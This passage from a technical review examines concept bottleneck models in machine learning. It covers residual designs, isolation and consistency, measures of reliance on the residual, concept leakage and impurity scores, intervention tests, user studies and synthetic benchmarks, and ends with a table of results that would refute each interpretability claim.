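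If r is flexible enough, the sum can represent any function of z, so the limit on accuracy disappears. But when both parts are trained together, the residual can supply part of the prediction that the concepts could have supplied. Suppose every apple has a "round" score of 1, a texture feature of 3 and a target of 1, and all three are 0 for other fruit. The model computes θ × round + φ × texture, with both weights starting at 0. Gradient descent on the squared error changes φ three times as fast as θ, because the texture feature is three times as large. Training stops when θ + 3φ = 1, which gives θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.3. The concept then supplies 0.1 of an apple's score and the residual 0.9, although roundness alone would have been enough.

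Barbiero and colleagues prevent this with a condition they call isolation. Training the full model and then switching off the residual must give the same result as training the concept part alone. To achieve it, they use two losses:

concept part: L(q(ĉ(z)), y)

residual: L(sg[q(ĉ(z))] + r(z), y)

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves the concept part's output unchanged but treats it as a constant in gradient calculations. The residual can therefore learn from the concept part's errors without changing the concept part. In the example, θ now rises to 1 and the remaining error vanishes, leaving nothing for the residual to correct.

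The stop-gradient protects the label predictor, but the concept scores also depend on the network that computes z. If the residual's loss still changes that network, the scores may differ from those of a model trained without the residual. Full isolation also requires preventing the residual's loss from changing that network.

A further condition, consistency, requires the full model to respond to interventions exactly as the concept part does. If a user changes the concept values from c to c′, then

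f(c′, z) − f(c, z) = q(c′) − q(c).

The additive model meets this condition because r(z) stays the same when a user overwrites a concept. However, the comparison uses logits, and equal changes in logits can produce very different changes in probability. For example, if setting "round" to 0 lowers the logit for "apple" by 0.5, the probability falls from 50% to 38% when the logit starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 97.1% when the residual has raised the logit to 4.

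Consistency can make a correction harmful. Suppose the concept part gives an apple 0.27 because the encoder underestimates its concept scores, and the residual has learned to add the missing 0.73. When a user corrects the concepts, the concept part rises to 1 and the total to 1.73, above the target of 1. Training the residual alongside true concept values avoids this, but the residual then doesn't learn to compensate for the encoder's mistakes.

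### Language models trained on children's stories

Barbiero and colleagues tested these ideas on five small language models, which they trained from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model had a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. An automatic procedure extracted 623 concepts from the text. In the four models with concepts, a linear layer turned the concept representations into scores for the next token. The researchers trained this layer on true concept values.

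The models were compared by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Residual | Parameters | Perplexity relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no concepts | 4.21 million | 1 |
| Concepts only | none | 4.92 million | more than 10 times as high |
| Unconstrained | trained without restrictions | 9.78 million | within a small factor |
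| Steerling-like | training encourages isolation and consistency | 6.07 million | within a small factor |
| Isolated | isolation built in, consistency encouraged | 6.02 million | about the same |

Using concepts alone increases perplexity tenfold here, a very large loss of 3.3 bits per token. Barbiero and colleagues take this as confirmation that the concepts lack information needed to predict the next token. That is surely part of the reason, but the comparison does not separate it from the limits of a linear predictor or from errors in the predicted concepts. A concepts-only model with a nonlinear predictor would help separate these causes.

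The isolated model has 43% more parameters than the ordinary one, so the two are not quite equivalent. Both are also tiny by current standards, with four layers and about 82 million tokens processed in training. Still, a residual would probably close the gap in larger models too, because it can learn whatever an ordinary network can. For the same reason, it could achieve the same perplexity even if the 623 concepts were meaningless, so matching the ordinary model is not evidence that the concepts contribute anything.

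### What the complete model still satisfies

The theory's second invariance requires the output to stay the same whenever all the concept scores do. Barbiero and colleagues list the isolated model as satisfying it by design and the model with an unconstrained residual as not satisfying it, but by their own definition both models violate it.

For example, an apple and an orange may both be round and small, so the concept part gives each a logit of 1 for "apple". If the residual adds 2 for red fruit and subtracts 2 for other fruit, the apple ends up at 3 and the orange at −1. The model gives the two fruits different answers although their concepts are the same. The gradient test described earlier also detects this problem. If the concept part outputs the concept score z₁ and the residual is z₂, the violation is 0.5 at every point, however the engineer trained the two parts.

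Other properties still hold. The residual acts as an intercept that varies from input to input, which the third invariance allows. If the label predictor is linear and the consistency condition holds, each concept's weight in the complete model's logits is the same for every input. A user can therefore calculate in advance how much a change in "round" will change the logit for "apple", and can also switch off the residual to get the prediction from the concept part alone.

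None of this explains the recovered accuracy. The residual can improve accuracy only on inputs where it changes the answer the concepts favoured. The design lets one model produce both an explained answer and a more accurate one, which is an advantage over training two separate networks. But the trade-off remains, because the user still has to choose between the two answers when they differ.

### Measuring reliance on the residual

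*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often a model's predictions change when the residual is replaced with a constant, either the residual's average over the training data or a value learned during training. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same.

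The score implies a simple limit on what a residual can do. Switching it off changes a share 1 − SIS of the predictions, so the accuracy it adds cannot exceed that share:

accuracy with the residual − accuracy without it ≤ 1 − SIS.

If a residual raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, at least 20% of the predictions must depend on it. This is true for any training method, including isolation.

A high score does not establish that the concepts contribute to the model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly labels apples, oranges, watermelons and strawberries as "apple" or "not apple", and all four fruits are equally common. If it always outputs "not apple" once the residual is removed, the score is 0.75. The score is also 0.75 if the concept part uses the rule "round and small means apple" and gets only the oranges wrong. For a label that applies to 1% of inputs, a concept part that never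 uses its concepts could score 0.99.

The score is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. They give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs, but their formula gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 inputs.

Other common measures can fail entirely to detect reliance on a residual. Correcting concepts may greatly improve a model's accuracy even if much of the prediction comes from elsewhere. An earlier score for task completeness compares how much information the concepts contain about the label with how much the concepts and input contain together. If the concepts determine the label, this score is at its maximum even when a linear predictor gives every concept a weight of 0 and relies on a single residual unit that encodes the label.

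Debot and Marra tested several models with residuals on photographs of celebrities and on the addition of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the residual, even for digits, where the concepts determine the sum and some of the label predictors were flexible enough to calculate it. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions greatly reduced this reliance, and models with flexible predictors then added digits accurately without the residual. Models with linear predictors were accurate only when they relied on the residual. Their concepts were complete in the sense of the earlier equation, but a linear predictor could not calculate the sum from them.

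On the celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted much of the total weight from residual units to named concepts such as grey hair. Comparing only the most accurate model of each kind probably favours a mild penalty, so the small difference does not show that complete independence would lower accuracy so little.

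One comparison model adds a residual to a concept part that has its own loss, much like the isolated design. This improved the independence score only slightly. Isolation ensures that a good concept part exists, but it does not make the complete model rely on it.

### A residual that responds to corrections

Consistency keeps the residual fixed when a user corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a design that does the opposite. It treats the logits of concepts and residual variables as jointly normally distributed, so that a correction to a concept also changes the residual variables that tend to vary with it. For one concept and one residual variable, the update is

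new residual mean = old residual mean + (covariance / concept variance) × (corrected logit − predicted logit).

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, a user who raises the logit for "small" from −1 to 2 raises the residual's mean by 1.5. The model then converts all the logits to yes-or-no values and passes them to a linear label predictor. Training includes the full-intervention loss described earlier.

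The researchers removed most of the concepts from two datasets and gave their model 20 residual variables.

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Same design without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| With a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual adds 23 percentage points of accuracy on the animal data. If 68.4% is close to the best accuracy that the predicted concepts allow, switching off the residual must change at least 23% of the answers. Even if the concept part were as accurate as the classifier that uses true concepts, more than 15% of the answers would still depend on the residual.

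In the bird results, by contrast, much of the loss must come from errors in predicting the concepts from photographs. The true values of the 22 concepts allow an accuracy of 84.9%, but the model without a residual reaches only 49.0%, and missing concepts cannot explain that gap. The concept labels are the voted ones discussed earlier, which include attributes that a photograph may not show.

The bird model with a residual also appears to beat the ordinary network, but a difference of 3 or 4 points between models may come from the training setup. The ordinary network uses no concepts, but it still scored differently (68.6%) in the experiment with all 112 concepts. With the complete concept sets, the residual made little difference, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 71.8% for birds and from 91.9% to 92.8% for animals.

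The number of residual variables matters less than the training. With 500 variables and no loss under full intervention, correcting the bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy. When training included that loss, correcting them improved accuracy strongly with either 20 or 500 variables, and the 20-variable model exceeded 90% once all the concepts were correct. But even 20 variables can hold a lot of information, since eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Marcou and colleagues also caution that the learned covariances may be weak, in which case correcting a concept leaves the residual almost unchanged.

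### Recovering accuracy without a residual

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reject residuals because part of the prediction then no longer depends on concepts. They also show that a bottleneck without a residual can be accurate for the wrong reason. Many recent models compute concept scores with one matrix and class scores with another, so the two steps together amount to a single matrix:

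W_f W_c z = Wz.

If the concept directions span the whole latent space, the label predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on z, whatever the concepts mean. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, such models exceeded 85% accuracy with random strings of letters as concepts, losing little accuracy because the concepts hardly restricted the label predictor.

Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear layer to the encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge. To recover accuracy, they train the label predictor to match both the true labels and the outputs of an opaque classifier, a technique called distillation. This gives the predictor more detailed guidance, while its predictions still depend only on the concept scores. Distillation can therefore narrow an accuracy gap caused by poor training, but not one caused by information missing from those scores. The concept scores are continuous,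 however, and may already carry more information about the image than the concept names suggest.

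## How concept-based explanations are tested

Task accuracy is one of the most common tests in the field, and the models that classified photographs accurately with random strings as concepts would have passed it. In their survey of bottleneck models, Knab and colleagues found that evaluations focus mostly on task accuracy, concept accuracy and the response to corrections, and rarely on how these relate to one another. The evidence also comes from few datasets. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. The bird photographs appear in 72 of them, so a flaw in the bird labels can affect more than half of these papers. The next most common dataset appears in 22, and the knee x-rays in 6.

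### From input to concept

Concept accuracy measures how often the encoder's outputs match the concept labels. A high score is easy to reach when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 2% of images, an encoder that always marks it absent is 98% accurate.

Small error rates on individual concepts can also produce a large error rate on the final prediction. Skirzyński and colleagues built a task in which a model checks completed Sudoku boards, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks that must contain every digit once. A board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true, so a single error is enough to reject a valid board. If an encoder gets each concept right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of valid boards.

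An accurate encoder may also rely on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the part of an input that is enough to determine the concept. For "red fruit" this might be the pixels of the fruit, without the bowl or the table. The paper introduces three tests of whether a concept score depends on anything outside this region.

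| Test | What changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Locality leakage | everything outside the region, in the most damaging way | the largest change in the concept score |
| Locality intervention | the whole image, replaced by another with the same concept value | the largest difference between the two concept scores |
| Locality masking | a patch over the region, or over the region of an unrelated concept | the change in the concept score for each patch |

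Despite its name, locality leakage is a different property from the leakage discussed so far. Written out for a concept j with region Rⱼ(x), it is

max |Eⱼ(x′) − Eⱼ(x)| over all x′ that agree with x inside Rⱼ(x),

averaged over the concepts.

The first experiment used artificial images with one to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so no shape gave information about another. Networks with three to seven layers predicted every concept perfectly. Even so, the worst changes outside a concept's region moved its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. None of the training changes tested brought the figure below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

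These results show that changes outside the region can cause errors in the encoder, but not that it normally relies on that part of the image, because specially designed changes also cause errors in ordinary image classifiers. The second test avoids artificial changes by comparing real images, but two images with the same concept value can also differ inside the region. For example, a perfect sphere and a slightly flattened apple may receive different scores for "round" because of their shapes rather than their backgrounds.

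The most practical test is to mask part of an image and measure how much the concept score changes. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was covered. Filling the patches with the average colour instead of black made little difference. These results fit the earlier finding that voted labels reward an encoder for recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. The difference was larger on photographs of everyday scenes, where the score changed by 0.144 when the relevant region was covered and by 0.095 when an unrelated one was.

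Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem on why this happens. Suppose a model already knows some concepts, and s of their values each predict another concept with an error of at most α. If each of these values occurs with probability at least β, they state that some rule predicts the other concept from the known ones alone with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The bound needs a further assumption, such as independence between the known concepts. Suppose three known concepts always occur together, appear in half of all images, and guarantee a fourth. The bound is then 0 + 0.5³ = 0.125. But if the fourth is also present in half of the remaining images, any rule based on the other three has an error of at least 0.25. The general point still holds, because training on strongly correlated concepts does little to make an encoder detect each one separately.

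Heat maps are another way to test location. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the positive importance in a concept's heat map falls inside the region annotators marked. The table shows the results for a standard bottleneck model with three ways of drawing the heat map. The second and third datasets label the parts of objects.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
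|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 95% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| PartImageNet | 99% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Pascal-Part | 96% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

On the bird images, the score more than doubles when the researchers change the heat-map method, so it depends on the method as well as the model. It also depends on the size of the region. A uniform heat map would score 0.05 for a part that covers 5% of the image, so the low scores for small parts are hard to interpret without that baseline.

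Alshami and colleagues also tested concepts more directly with SUB, a set of artificial bird images in which one attribute of a species has been replaced with another. Six bottleneck models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly classified the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. The images look unlike the training photographs, which may explain some of the errors. But one would expect this pattern from models that have memorised a list of attributes for each species.

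### What else a representation contains

A concept score can be accurate and come from the right region, yet still leak information about other concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) calls this information an impurity and proposes two scores to measure it.

The oracle impurity score asks how well the representation of one concept predicts each of the others. For every pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the representation of concept i. Its ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, becomes entry (i, j) of a matrix π(Ĉ). A second matrix, π(C), contains the same figures for predictions from the true concept values. The score is

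OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(Ĉ) − π(C)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting π(C) means that a representation is not penalised for correlations that exist between the concepts themselves.

Suppose apples, watermelons, strawberries and pineapples are equally common. Knowing whether a fruit is round then doesn't help predict whether it is small, so the entry for the true values is 0.5. If the score for "round" is 0.90 for apples, 0.95 for watermelons, 0.05 for strawberries and 0.10 for pineapples, the small fruit can also be identified perfectly from that score, so the entry for the scores is 1. If "small" has a pure representation, only this entry differs, so OIS = (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5.

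To test the score, the researchers made two artificial representations of five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, a present concept received a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one received a value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots and chose the slot according to which of the other four concepts were present, so each value revealed all five concepts. The oracle score rose from 4.7% in the pure version to 22.6% in the impure one, while four established measures of disentanglement changed by half a percentage point or less.

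The score detects the difference but greatly understates it. With the correlations in this experiment, the true value of one concept predicts another with an ROC-AUC of about 0.58. If the small networks had decoded every concept perfectly, all 20 off-diagonal entries would have risen to 1, and the score would have been about 75%. A low oracle score can therefore mean either that the representation is pure or that the small networks failed to detect the impurity.

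The niche impurity score measures information about concepts that is spread over several representations. For each concept, it removes the representations that correlate with the concept more strongly than a threshold β, then measures how well the remaining ones predict it. The final score is the average over all concepts and thresholds. A score of 50% should mean that the remaining representations contain no information about the concepts they are used to predict, but the pure representation scored 66% and the impure one 72%. This is probably because the score, unlike the first, does not subtract the information that the true concepts contain about one another.

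More seriously, Parisini and colleagues report that in the pairs of models they compared, the niche score tended to be lower when leakage was higher. A score meant to warn of leakage should rise with it. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

Impurity scores are most useful when concept accuracy does not reveal a problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on images of simple shapes. In one model's training images, the background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On images without these backgrounds, both models predicted the concepts well, but the one trained with them predicted the labels much less accurately. Both of its impurity scores were higher, which suggests that its concept representations also encoded the background.

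Comparing accuracies is sometimes enough to detect leakage. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, a classifier given the true concept values was only about 12% accurate, while three bottleneck models with continuous representations reached 71% to 75%. Most of the models' accuracy must come from information that the true concepts lack. Alshami and colleagues nevertheless suggest that high concept accuracy limited the leakage in these models, but the concepts-task score they used can miss leakage spread over several concepts.

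### From concept to task

The usual test of the second link is a curve that shows how accuracy changes as someone corrects more and more concepts. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) generalises these curves with a measure called intervenability. Let π be a rule for choosing edited concept values c′, such as "correct one concept at random". Intervenability is the average reduction in the task loss:

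E[ℓ(q(ĉ), y) − ℓ(q(c′), y)],

where the average runs over the inputs and the edits that π produces.

In the running example, an apple scores 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and the predictor multiplies them to get 0.27. With squared error, the loss is 0.73² = 0.53. Correcting "round" raises the output to 0.3 and reduces the loss to 0.49. Correcting "small" instead raises the output to 0.9 and reduces the loss to 0.01. If π picks either concept with equal probability, the average loss after correction is 0.25, so the intervenability for this photograph is 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28.

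The measure also applies to a network without a concept layer, where the intervention edits the activations at an inner layer. Its value depends on π and on how often the encoder is wrong. Two papers that choose concepts differently may therefore report different values for the same model. An encoder that already predicts every concept exactly has an intervenability of 0 under correction, even if the label depends entirely on its concepts. Like the average losses discussed earlier, the measure can hide harm to individual predictions.

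Skirzyński and colleagues connect corrections to two practical uses. For decision support, their measure is the accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an opaque model:

gain = accuracy(corrected bottleneck) − accuracy(opaque model).

In this test, a person helps the concept bottleneck model but not the opaque model. This is reasonable when the person can recognise the concepts but could not judge the label, as in the benchmark. A doctor who can do both might also improve on the opaque model's answer, so a fair comparison would need to let the doctor help both models.

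For automation, the model may decline to answer, and it must reach a fixed accuracy on the cases it does answer. The measure is

work saved = share of cases answered − average share of concepts checked by a person.

Suppose a Sudoku checker can answer 20% of cases on its own, and 40% if a person checks an average of 2 of the 27 concepts per board. The work saved is the fraction of cases answered minus the fraction of concepts checked. It rises from 0.20 to 0.40 − 2/27 = 0.33, so the checks are worth making. If the person had to check nine concepts per board to reach 40%, the work saved would be 0.07, less than the 0.20 saved without help.

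Alshami and colleagues instead combine leakage, heat-map location and purity into a score they call intervention risk and present as a heuristic. Purity here means how much better a true concept matches its best predicted concept than its second best. Computing the score doesn't involve correcting any concepts, so it cannot replace the curves unless researchers show that it predicts them.

None of these tests requires the concept names to mean anything, so one control is to replace the concepts with meaningless ones. When Tapli and colleagues used random words as concepts, the accuracy of their nonlinear model on 100 ImageNet classes fell by about 25 percentage points. This model therefore depends on the choice of concepts, unlike the linear models described earlier. But its accuracy with random words was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so good accuracy with sensible concepts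 is weak evidence that the model uses their meaning.

### Small changes to the input

An explanation is hard to rely on if it changes when the image barely does. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, July 2026) audits concept scores in four steps.

1. They alter regions of an image and record how each concept score changes.
2. They give more weight to altered images that are closer to the original.
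3. They fit a simpler model, made of decision trees, that predicts the change in the score from the regions altered.
4. They use the results to assess five properties: whether the important regions are the right ones (attribution accuracy), how well the simpler model fits (fidelity), and the explanation's faithfulness, stability and consistency.

One study compared two ways of finding concepts such as lesions and blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The first used MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the second used a vision-language model. MedSAM located the concepts better, and a simpler model accounted for 85% of the variance in its scores. The vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image defects, a difference that a single robustness score would have hidden.

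A good fit in the third step means that the simpler model predicts how the concept score responds to changes, not that the response is correct. For example, a "lesion" detector that always reacted to a camera mark would be easy to fit and perfectly stable. The audit also tests only the concept scores, so it cannot establish that a diagnosis depends on them.

### Whether people can use the explanation

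Poeta and colleagues sort human studies by what they measure. Some test whether an explanation is understandable, for example by having people describe a concept in their own words. Others test whether a discovered concept is coherent. In an intruder test, people see several images that activate a concept and one that does not, and try to pick the odd one out. A third group tests whether explanations are useful, for example by having people find a classifier's bias or predict its output.

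Only the third kind comes close to testing the agreement between a model and its user. People can find the intruder among pictures of grass even if the network ignores grass when it classifies an image. Knab and colleagues report that user studies of bottleneck models are rare and often test only whether the concept names are meaningful. Papers that claim explanations help with debugging often rely on simulated users. Testing real users matters because, in the earlier study with 465 participants, two established concept methods gave people little or no help in predicting a classifier's output.

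Studies with people are slow, and their results depend on the participants, the wording of the questions and the design of the interface, so researchers look for automatic substitutes. Alshami and colleagues compared two measures of whether a discovered concept has a single meaning. Both start from the 15 images that activate the concept most. The first uses a vision-language model to describe the relevant regions, and more varied descriptions give a worse score. The second represents the regions with the image network DINOv2 and checks whether they form separate clusters.

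The two measures disagreed about two methods based on sparse autoencoders, which the first ranked among the worst and the second ranked best. Alshami and colleagues prefer the second, which they designed after noticing that the first contradicted earlier user studies and the developers' reports. Choosing a measure because it gives the expected answer is risky, but they also ran their own user study, in which both measures correlated with people's judgements, the second somewhat more strongly. Either measure can help screen thousands of concepts.

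### Tasks with a known answer

When a test fails on real photographs, it is often unclear whether the cause is the model, the labels or an incomplete set of concepts. Synthetic benchmarks remove this doubt because the researchers write the rule that determines the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues generate images of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts, each with two basic forms, such as a round or square head. The forms of the feet are further divided into ten shapes and those of the hands into six, which gives 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 different robots.

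The researchers choose how a robot's body parts determine its type, which parts are annotated and how many labels are wrong. They can hide a relevant concept, leave one foot shape out of the training data, or lower the resolution until knees are no longer visible. They can also present the same robots as text or as a table of true concept values. The table removes all errors in detecting concepts, so a model that succeeds on the table but fails on the images is failing to detect the concepts.

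Tests on the robots are less realistic than tests on x-rays. The robots' body parts are clearly defined and researchers control how they vary, whereas "narrowed joint space" is a matter of degree and tends to occur together with other findings. Because the robots provide favourable conditions, failure on them is strong evidence against a method. Success shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for a hospital's x-rays.

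### Which test could refute which claim

An experiment can refute the claim that a particular model satisfies a definition of interpretability, but not the definition itself. For each framework, the table lists a result that would count against such a claim.

| Framework and its claim about a model | Result that would refute the claim | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck: the prediction rests on the named concepts | editing a concept in the image leaves its score unchanged, or meaningless concepts work equally well | what else the scores contain |
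| Concept directions: the output responds to the concept | the direction responds equally to images that lack the concept but share its usual surroundings | whether other concepts matter more |
| Inference equivariance: the user and the model reach the same conclusion | people who know the concept values predict the output wrongly | inputs outside the test, and swapped meanings |
| Standard Interpretable Model: the output changes only when a concept does | two inputs have the same concept scores but different outputs | whether the scores mean what the user thinks |
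| Identifiability: the data determine the concepts | two training runs fit equally well but learn different concepts | whether the assumptions hold for real data |
| Completeness: the concepts are enough to recover the output | the best available predictor fails because two inputs with the same concept representations have different outputs | whether the concepts have any meaning |
| Benign leakage: extra information does not interfere with corrections | correcting a few concepts often makes individual predictions worse, and removing the extra information prevents this | whether the user can account for the prediction |
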